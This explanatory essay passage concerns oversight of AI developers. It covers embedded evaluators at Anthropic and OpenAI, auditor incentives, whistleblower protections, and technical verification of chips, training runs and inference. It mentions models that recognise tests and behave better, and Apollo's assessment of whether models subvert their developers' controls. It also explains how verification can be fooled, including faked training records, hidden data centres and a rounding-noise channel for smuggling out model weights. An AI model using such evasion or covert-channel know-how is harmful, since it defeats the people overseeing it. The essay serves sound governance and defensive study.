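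A company's assets also limit the fine. If the developer owns only 0.9, a fine of 1.46 is in practice a fine of 0.9, which is too small to deter cheating. A compulsory scheme removes the option of staying out, but a developer that expects frequent wrongful fines could still move abroad or close. Both bounds also assume that developers care only about average outcomes. If a single wrongful fine could bankrupt a company, the company would stay away sooner than the formula predicts.

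These measures only work if the regulator inspects, and more accurate inspection is often better than a larger fine. If cheats had to pay 90% of the time instead of 50%, the smallest effective fine would fall from 1.02 to 0.54, provided the extra scrutiny did not lead to more false accusations.

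## Admitting outside evaluators and protecting insiders who report

A fine deters a developer only if somebody finds the breach, and most of the evidence is inside the company. Outsiders can get that evidence if the developer admits an evaluator, which is an outside organisation that tests its models or assesses its safety practices, or if employees report what they know. The developer usually has some control over both, because it decides which documents the evaluator sees and whether an employee who speaks up keeps her job. A favourable report is weaker evidence when the developer has more of this control.

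### What a clean report is worth

Suppose outsiders think there is a 60% chance that a developer is keeping its safety promises. The evaluator who inspects it catches 70% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of compliant developers. Out of 100 such developers, the evaluator would clear 57 of the 60 that comply and 12 of the 40 that don't. A clean report therefore raises the chance of compliance to 57/69, or about 83%, and an adverse report lowers it to about 10%.

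Now suppose outsiders hear only about adverse reports, and the developer can suppress half of them. Of the 60 compliant developers, 58.5 on average have no public adverse report against them. Of the 40 others, the evaluator flags 28, but only 14 of those reports become public, so 26 look clean. The absence of an adverse report then raises the chance of compliance only to 58.5/84.5, or about 69%. If the developer has a full veto and always uses it, nobody sees an adverse report and the chance stays at 60%.

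In general, let *q* be the prior chance of compliance, *d* the share of violations the evaluator catches, *f* the share of compliant developers it wrongly flags, and *v* the share of adverse reports the developer can suppress. If no adverse report appears, the chance of compliance is

*q*[1 − *f*(1 − *v*)] / {*q*[1 − *f*(1 − *v*)] + (1 − *q*)[1 − *d*(1 − *v*)]}.

This assumes that outsiders cannot tell a suppressed report from one that never existed. If the evaluator may announce that the developer blocked its report, the developer gains much less by blocking it. If the developer were known to block only adverse reports, outsiders could infer from the announcement that the report was adverse, and their estimate of the chance that the developer complied would fall to 10%. Real developers also have trade secrets to protect, so suppose it blocks half of the adverse reports and a tenth of the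 clean ones. The announcement then lowers the estimate to about 32%, without the evaluator revealing any secret.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might pursue aims that the companies did not intend. METR states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

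Restricting what an evaluator can see does about as much damage as suppressing its reports, even if the evaluator is honest and publishes everything it finds. If half of all violations happen in parts of the company that the evaluator cannot enter, it catches 35% of all violations instead of 70%, and a clean report again raises the chance of compliance only to about 69%.

The developer can also secretly hire three evaluators and publish only one clean report. If it has broken its promises, there is about a 66% chance that at least one of the three will miss the violation, so the clean report should raise a reader's estimate of the chance of compliance only to about 70%. If the developer had to publish all three reports and all were clean, the estimate would be 98%. That second figure is too high if the evaluators make the same mistakes, which they may well do if they all rely on documents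 that the developer selected.

### Why evaluators want to work inside the company

OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its AI models for several years, starting with GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of deception, hacking and laboratory planning, among other things. These arrangements gave evaluators few rights. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had tried informal procedures with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, but did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access.

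Evaluators often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and nobody can learn about these by questioning the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

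Embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and people, are meant to solve these problems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them in an essay in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same access on September 12. Six days later, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets five conditions:

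- Evaluators have full editorial control. Developers do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on what they find.
- Each developer admits several evaluators with different expertise, who may say where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The process for making redactions has a time limit and may protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
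- Developers do not retaliate against unflattering findings, and evaluators can be confident that their funding will continue.
- Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees who do comparable work, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

The signatories include staff of METR and Transluce, two of the organisations that hoped to do the embedding, although everyone signed in a personal capacity. These staff had an interest in asking for a lot. Still, each condition addresses a factor that changed the result in the example: how many violations the evaluator catches, who chose the evaluator, and how much the developer can withhold from publication.

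### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15, 2026. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend.

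Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. This resembles the disclosed block in the example, which removes much of the benefit of hiding a bad result. The arrangement was a change in Anthropic's position. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

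Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second tier |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could block publication of the review, but because it has announced the review, outsiders would at least notice if it never appeared and would have good reason to ask why.

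METR has criticised Anthropic in public before. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with AI automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR thought was weak evidence about the overall level of risk because of its size, questions and framing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took later changes into account and reached the same verdict. In November, three weeks after the new arrangement became public, METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment led to concern in the field and calls for regulation.

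These publications are better evidence of METR's independence than the contract is, because they would not have been published if Anthropic had a veto and always used it. But they can't show what would happen to a finding that threatened a major release, when Anthropic would have far more to lose.

Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects to Anthropic's comparison of METR with the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Banks get whole teams of examiners, who follow procedures established over decades. Six people with employee-level access also receive a large volume of documents, and Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up. His firm sells security services, so he has a reason to want more testing, but a recent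 investigation supports his concern. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers, two of them from METR, had six days on site at OpenAI to study the Hugging Face break-in. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which often left out key details or got things wrong.

### OpenAI's four assessors

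On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe each organisation's terms in some detail.

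| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| What it may see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, with three exceptions | Material on agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Whom it may interview | Staff, whom Anthropic encourages to talk | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
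| What the company can keep out | Narrow categories of information | Confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Any non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What it may say about these limits | It may dispute redactions | It may explain how redactions affect its conclusions | It will list refused requests and say whether redactions mattered |

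METR's work at OpenAI will focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The two have preliminarily agreed to a second assessment that would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire, by contrast, will analyse the inner workings of models during training and help debug them, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, remarks that this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer. But the AI Evaluator Forum asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer, and someone who helps fix a model has a conflict of interest when reporting whether it still has problems.

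OpenAI does better than Anthropic on one of the Forum's conditions because it has admitted four organisations with different expertise, while Anthropic has given deep access to only one. OpenAI also allows Transluce to take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's full, unredacted report. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace, but pays it nothing else.

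Its restrictions on publication fall further short. The Forum would limit how long redaction can take and allow it only for a few listed purposes. OpenAI, however, can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could cover nearly everything an embedded evaluator is there to see. Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap given Apollo's argument that some of the worst risks arise before release.

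The rules on interviews are stricter still. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can suggest people to talk to, but OpenAI chooses them. If anyone else approaches the assessors, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This last rule is reasonable because employees can be mistaken and a report shouldn't present gossip as fact, and Apollo may say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. The rule about unapproved staff has no such safeguard, so a worried employee whom OpenAI did not choose cannot discuss a concern with Apollo without OpenAI finding out.

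### Altman's pledge of employee-like access

Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, who tell evaluators what they are missing, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

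OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the access was deep and covered some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's stronger promise. He is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose capable evaluators, but he concludes that it has not kept that promise.

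He seems to be right about the pledge, since one of the assessors says much the same about its own access. It is harder to say whether OpenAI has broken the pledge, because "employee-like" has no agreed meaning, OpenAI calls this a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access early in 2027. Mother Jones goes further and calls the assessments not truly independent, because OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI. The magazine's objection also applies in part to Anthropic, since both companies choose their evaluators.

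OpenAI had already set out its own principles for good assessments in September. One of the seven is that developers should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit. But if assessors find that the company skipped a test, attackers have nothing to exploit, and a delay would mostly help the company.

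### When the auditor depends on the client

An evaluator with excellent access can still fail. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five biggest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron for years and approved accounts that hid large debts. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff had shredded documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm's clients had left long before.

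Andersen's reputational bond should have prevented this, since Enron's fees came to well under 1% of the firm's revenue and the firm was risking all of it. But the partners who dealt with Enron depended on it for much of their standing, and would have borne only a small part of the firm's losses. When Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting expert, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. OpenAI's right to approve Transluce's staff carries a similar danger. OpenAI can reasonably screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it also screened out the people most likely to object.

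There is experimental evidence that auditors report more truthfully when the firms they audit don't choose or pay them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. These auditors tended to report figures just below the legal limit when the real ones were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. Smokestack emissions are much easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, so repeat measurements would expose fewer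 lenient AI evaluators.

AI evaluators that refuse a developer's money can still depend on its goodwill, because an evaluator has little to report if no company gives it access. Evaluators may also hope that the developer will hire them or buy their company. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could be more valuable by staying independent. OpenAI's protocols for the assessments include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, but these would do little to stop evaluators from softening their reports to get invited back.

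### Paying auditors to be vigilant

A government could take over paying the auditors, but it would have to decide what to pay them for. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, argue that paying them for each violation they find would be a mistake.

In one model, governments license private regulators, in effect auditors that can impose penalties, and every AI company must use one. The auditor first decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. Companies see how thorough it is before they decide whether to work safely. If a thorough auditor catches an unsafe company, it makes the company slow down, so that a safe rival is more likely to win the race. A company slowed to half the safe speed would still have a one-in-three chance of finishing first.

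Suppose a thorough audit costs the auditor 1 per company, a lax auditor catches no unsafe companies, and the government has 2 to spend per company. Companies behave safely if their auditor is thorough and unsafely if it is lax.

| Auditor | What companies do | Profit if paid per violation found | Profit if paid unless it misses a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | Work safely | 0 − 1 = −1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
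| Lax | Cut corners | 0 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a thorough auditor deters companies from cheating and then has no violations to be paid for. If companies cheated anyway and the auditor caught 70% of them, it would earn 1.4, for a profit of 0.4. A bounty therefore supports good auditors only while they fail to deter companies. Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", which pay the auditor unless the government discovers that it missed something it should have caught.

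That exception means the government has to check some of the companies itself. If it discovers a lax auditor's failures with probability *d*, the lax auditor earns 2(1 − *d*) on average and a thorough one earns 1, so thoroughness is more profitable only if the government discovers more than half of the failures. Doubling the payment to 4 would lower that threshold to a quarter. But Bova and colleagues warn against paying too generously, because companies would then face strict oversight even where the danger is small and caution only slows them down.

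The model offers a solution to the problem that Alalawi and colleagues found, in which lax regulators do better than those who enforce the rules. It depends on companies being able to tell a thorough auditor from a lax one, which they probably can, since they work with their auditors every day. It also assumes that a missed violation eventually comes to light, as financial fraud tends to do when the money runs out. A company that skipped a safety test and got lucky might never be found out, and its lax auditor would still be paid in full.

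California's legislators have considered bills to require audits of AI developers and to oversee the auditors. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly independent audits of the largest developers. An early draft of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have required them from 2030, but the legislature removed the requirement before passing the bill. Under the 2025 draft of AB 1405, AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, and people could report misconduct to that agency.

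The 2025 draft of SB 813 came closer to the market in Bova and colleagues' model. Under the draft, the state would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Developers would have had a strong reason to seek certification, but also to seek it from the most lenient body. Whether such a scheme improved safety would depend on how quickly the state noticed a bad certifier and revoked its designation.

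### Employees as a second source

Employees see things that no evaluator thinks to ask about, and sometimes many of them know about the same violation. Suppose ten people know about a violation and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 65%. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 2%, the chance of at least one report falls to 18%.

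Protecting employees who report problems also helps developers that have done nothing wrong. After a clean report from the evaluator in the first example, outsiders put the chance of compliance at 83%. If they also know that employees can speak freely and none has complained, that estimate rises to about 93%, assuming that employees make no false reports. If they know that employees are afraid to speak, the lack of complaints raises it only to 85%.

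The employee has little incentive to report. If she has $5 million in shares that she would lose on dismissal, and thinks there is a 20% chance that reporting will get her fired, her expected loss from reporting is $1 million, and most of the benefit goes to strangers. Sherron Watkins, a vice-president at Enron, warned its chairman in August 2001 that accounting scandals could destroy the company. Within days, one of Enron's outside lawyers advised it that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. Watkins kept her job, but the company did not act on her warning in time.

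Congress responded to Enron by protecting employees of listed companies who report securities fraud, but many AI dangers involve no fraud and may break no law. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

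California's SB 53 partly fills the gap. Since January 2026, developers of the most powerful models may not retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if no other law has been broken. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

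The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem may have to rely on more general laws. It also covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, not reports to newspapers. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it can protect people who go public if official channels fail or the danger is imminent.

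Even where the law protects employees, outsiders often cannot tell why a company fired someone. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. In an interview that June, he said he had sent board members a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. OpenAI later accused him of leaking because he had shared a safety document with outside researchers. He considered the document harmless and said the company told him it was firing him, rather than warning him, because of the memo. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

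Both accounts fit the public facts, because a company that wants to punish a critic can usually find some breach of confidentiality to cite, and one that is only enforcing its rules will sometimes punish a critic who broke them. SB 53 divides the burden of proof to deal with this. The employee must show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This favours the employee, but it helps her only after she has lost her income and found a lawyer.

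An embedded evaluator could give employees a safer way to raise concerns, because they could talk to someone on site. But SB 53 does not list private evaluators among those who may receive a protected report, so the safety of talking to one depends largely on the developer's own terms. Anthropic has encouraged its employees to talk to METR, while an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list cannot properly discuss a concern with Apollo until Apollo has told OpenAI.

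## Checking technical claims without exposing secrets

An embedded evaluator relies heavily on documents and people that the developer controls, and rival companies or governments are unlikely to want each other's staff in the building. Outsiders can instead check some claims about AI by counting chips, measuring electricity or repeating part of a calculation. *Verification* means checking a claim with evidence that does not depend on trusting the party making it. It is hard to get that evidence without also getting the developer's models, data and methods.

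### Four claims and how hard they are to prove

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says an inspector has to confirm both that a party accurately described the computing it declared and that the party did no other large-scale computing. Four claims cover most of what a developer or a state might need to prove.

| Claim | What would support it | What could go wrong |
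|---|---|---|
| "We own 100,000 AI chips, and they are at these sites." | A register that follows each chip from the factory, with spot checks | Some chips are older than the register, or smugglers have moved them |
| "The model we released is the one the evaluator tested." | A fingerprint of the tested model, and repeats of some of the released model's answers | Different computers round numbers differently |
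| "We trained this model as we declared." | A sealed record of the training run, and repeats of random parts | The developer fakes the record, or refuses to show its data and code |
| "We carried out no other large training run." | An account of everything the chips did, and confidence that no chips are missing | The developer has a hidden data centre |

Chips are the easiest to check because they are physical objects that only a few factories can make. Comparing a released model with a tested one is also fairly easy, since a finished model's weights are fixed and the same weights should give the same answers. A training run is harder because it can take months and leaves far more to check. The last claim is the hardest because it depends on the others, and even after confirming every registered chip and every declared run, an inspector still has to rule out an undeclared data centre.

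### Registering and inspecting chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a design for detecting forbidden training runs from traces on the chips that carried them out. It works in four steps:

1. Inspectors watch the factories, of which fewer than two dozen could make suitable chips in 2023. They enter each chip's serial number and owner in a directory and update it when an owner sells or scraps a chip.
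2. At random moments, the chip's built-in software copies the part of the model in its memory to the owner's storage and keeps a *hash* of it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing the file changes the code, and nobody can work back from the code to the file.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from the directory, confirm that the owner still has them, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
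4. For each hash, the owner has to produce the record of a permitted training run that explains it.

Because the owner can't predict when the chip will make a copy, it can't swap in a harmless model just beforehand.

Inspectors need to find only one chip from a forbidden run. Let *u* be the share of the owner's chips that took part and *c* the chance that such a chip holds an incriminating hash. The chance of finding at least one in *n* inspections is

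1 − (1 − *uc*)ⁿ.

Suppose a company owns 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips and spends a year on a forbidden run of about 10²⁵ operations. The run would take 314 chips at full speed by Shavit's figures, or 0.3% of the total. If each chip makes a copy every ten days on average and inspectors look back over a month, *c* is about 95%. Roughly 770 inspections spread over the year would then give a 90% chance of catching the run. A run 13 times as large would occupy more chips, so about 60 inspections would be enough. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could watch for a 10²⁵-operation run on ten million faster chips worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks on nuclear material, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

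These figures assume that the directory lists every chip. By 2023, manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to find them all. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, which is hard to tell apart from AI training. Shavit would exempt some chips from monitoring until somebody solves this problem, so an owner could use exempt chips for a forbidden training run.

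### Repeating random parts of a training run

A hash from a chip is useful only if the inspector can check the record that is supposed to explain it. In Shavit's design, that record contains the developer's settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints (copies of the whole model saved at intervals). The developer first gives the inspector hashes of the record, which let the inspector detect later changes but don't reveal the contents. The inspector then picks random segments of the training, each running from one checkpoint to the next. For each segment, a computer loads the starting checkpoint, repeats the training on the recorded data, and compares the result with the ending checkpoint.

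Suppose the developer falsified 1% of the segments and the inspector recomputes 300 random ones. Each has a 99% chance of being genuine, so the chance that all 300 are genuine is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If 1% of the segments in a record are false, an inspector who reruns 300 segments chosen at random has about a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. This holds whether the record has 30,000 segments or 3 million. With 30,000 segments of equal length, the check takes about 1% of the computing used in the original run.

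This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The record is complete. A developer that left a second training run out of it altogether would pass, however many segments the inspector recomputed.
- The developer fixed the record before the inspector drew the sample, and could not predict the draw.
- Recomputing a false segment always exposes it. If it does so only half the time, the chance of catching the developer falls to 78%.
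- Genuine segments always pass. If 1% of them fail because computers round differently, an honest developer has a 95% chance of at least one failure.
- The developer falsified as much as 1%. At 0.1%, the chance of catching it falls to 26%. If it falsified only one segment in 30,000, the chance is 1%.

A developer may also be able to fake a record that survives recomputation. Shavit built on an earlier method, proof-of-learning, and other researchers have since found fakes that pass that method's checks. One crude trick is to present a long training run as several short ones, each supposedly starting from scratch. Inspectors can prevent this by requiring every run to start from random numbers that anyone can regenerate. They can also require the developer to commit to its data and settings in advance, which makes a record much harder to invent afterwards. But in reinforcement learning, a model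 often learns from its own attempts, so the developer doesn't have all the data in advance. This gap is serious because OpenAI's largest planned run in 2026 used reinforcement learning.

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a small working version of the replay check. It is designed for a client that pays another company to fine-tune a model (train an existing model further) and wants to know whether the company did the work. The system seals a record of every training step, then repeats a sample of them. In tests on a model with 7 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), it detected false reports and skipped steps. The researchers also reproduced 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

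They tried to save time by concentrating on steps with unusual measurements. On a smaller model, this cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests designed to catch changes to the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. But skipped steps seldom looked unusual. Only one in 15 was flagged as suspicious, compared with nine in 15 of the learning-rate changes, and an audit designed to catch skipped steps took 38% longer than one that sampled evenly. The researchers also chose their sample sizes knowing where they had planted the cheating, which a real auditor would not know. The auditor in their system sees the model and its training data, which a client might well be entitled to see but a rival would not.

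### Matching the released model to the tested one

A developer could pass a test honestly and then release a different model. To prevent this, the evaluator can keep a hash of the weights it tested. An auditor can later recompute some of the released model's answers with those weights.

Rounding makes it harder to check an AI computation by repeating it on another machine. If a computer rounds every result to three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. AI chips do huge numbers of additions in an order that depends on the hardware and software, so the same model can give slightly different results on different machines. If an auditor tolerates small differences, a cheat can hide some changes within that tolerance.

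Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of these differences are predictable. To predict them, the auditor needs to know the chip type, the weights, the software versions, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed together. The developer can record the number of requests by logging one extra number per step, and it doesn't have to slow its system down. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that exactly reproduced the results of four types of NVIDIA chip on parts of a 4-billion-parameter model. The auditor can then use the rounding errors to identify which hardware and software the developer used.

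If a provider misreports one answer in a thousand, checking 3,200 answers gives a 96% chance of catching at least one false report. Cankaya estimates that, for answers of average length, three processors could do the basic arithmetic for these checks in a day, but imitating the chips would take at least ten times as many processors. The method failed on some compressed models because of software that adds numbers in an unpredictable order. The program does not yet handle the mixture-of-experts design that most frontier models use, and Cankaya did not test it on training.

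Auditors can also use a much weaker test if they repeat it often enough. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a server that cheats on a tenth of its requests and a test that detects only 1% of the false answers. About 3,000 random checks give a 95% chance of catching the server. But random checks would probably miss a provider that secretly gave one customer a dangerous model for a few questions. Confirming that the weights match also doesn't show that the developer kept its other safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, so an auditor has to check those separately.

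### Signed statements from chips

Hardware attestation uses a secret key inside a chip. When the chip starts, it calculates a hash of the software it has loaded and uses the key to sign a statement containing that hash. An outsider can check the signature with a matching public key from the manufacturer. A developer could use such statements to show that its chips are running approved software, and perhaps a particular model.

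*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) combines attestation with recomputation. The client repeats blocks of a training run inside a protected part of a processor, which is meant to keep the provider's model private. The client compares hashes to check that nobody has changed the record, and allows small numerical differences when checking the calculation.

Attestation works only if the outsider trusts the chip. Shavit warns that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, and therefore proposes tamper-evident packaging and inspections. The manufacturer could also build in a backdoor, so a Chinese inspector has little reason to rely on a key that an American company installed. Baker and colleagues note that some of these security features are already common, but owners might have to replace chips that lack adequate protection.

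### Proving a result without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, a woman can prove to a colour-blind friend that a red ball and a green ball differ. The friend hides them behind his back, swaps them or not, and shows them again, and she says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. He becomes convinced that they differ without learning which is red.

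A developer can prove that a model gave a particular result without revealing its weights. The developer first commits to the weights, much as it would by publishing a hash, and the auditor then chooses test questions. The developer runs the model and produces a mathematical proof that those weights gave the reported result. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), this step took 41 to 59 seconds for models with somewhat over a billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second.

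These proofs cover only the finished model, so the time they take doesn't depend on how long the developer trained it. They don't show how the developer trained that model or whether it trained others. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains that proving a whole training run is much harder because the proof has to cover every update to the weights, the internal state of the training software and the random choice of data. A proof of a test score also doesn't show that the test measured the model well, so a developer can prove a misleading score if its model recognised the test.

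### Monitoring networks and power

Inspectors could also monitor what goes in and out of a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway that hashes all the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The inspector receives only the hashes, but can later pick some of them and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work accounts for it.

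Optical splitters give each side a copy of the light signal, so the two sides don't have to trust the same processor. The operator can confirm that the inspector receives only hashes, and the inspector can confirm that the operator hasn't changed them. The gateway also overwrites unused parts of messages and evens out their timing, because an operator could hide information in either.

The researchers have not built the hardware. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. They expect specialised equipment to be fast enough and think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

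They also found that if auditors tolerate small rounding differences, an operator can hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token, or fragment of text, that a model produces. In a fully occupied data centre with 200,000 chips, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact recomputation could close most of this leak. But the gateway would not prevent secret training inside the building, and it works only if inspectors have found every cable.

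To rule out secret training, inspectors have to account for all the computing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that an operator prove what each job was and show that the jobs add up to the data centre's full capacity. Power meters could help to confirm the total, but Baker and colleagues list predicting how much power a given job should draw as an open problem. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips has 300,000 chip-days in a month. If inspectors can estimate its use only to within 10%, they could miss 30,000. By Shavit's figures, that is enough to train PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022, if the chips work at full speed.

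None of this equipment helps at a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Baker and colleagues therefore add whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and staff interviews to network taps, power sensors and features built into chips. They describe these six layers as largely independent. If three independent methods each caught 60% of violations, only about 6% would escape all three. But a hidden data centre has neither taps nor sensors, so those methods would fail together, and inspectors would have to rely on the chip directory, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify compliance with confidence, but that cheats could probably get around the technical layers until research has advanced a great deal.

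### When inspection reveals too much

Inspectors would catch more violations if they could go anywhere and read everything. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states seldom allow this. In their model, state B can secretly try to arm at a cost of *k*, and succeeds with probability *λ*. If the attempt fails, state A detects it with probability *τ*, while a successful attempt becomes obvious. An agreement saves the two sides *S* in arms and fighting, and A can offer up to that amount to reward B for complying. Let *G* be what B gains by arming successfully, compared with what it gets if A punishes it. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, an agreement can keep B honest if

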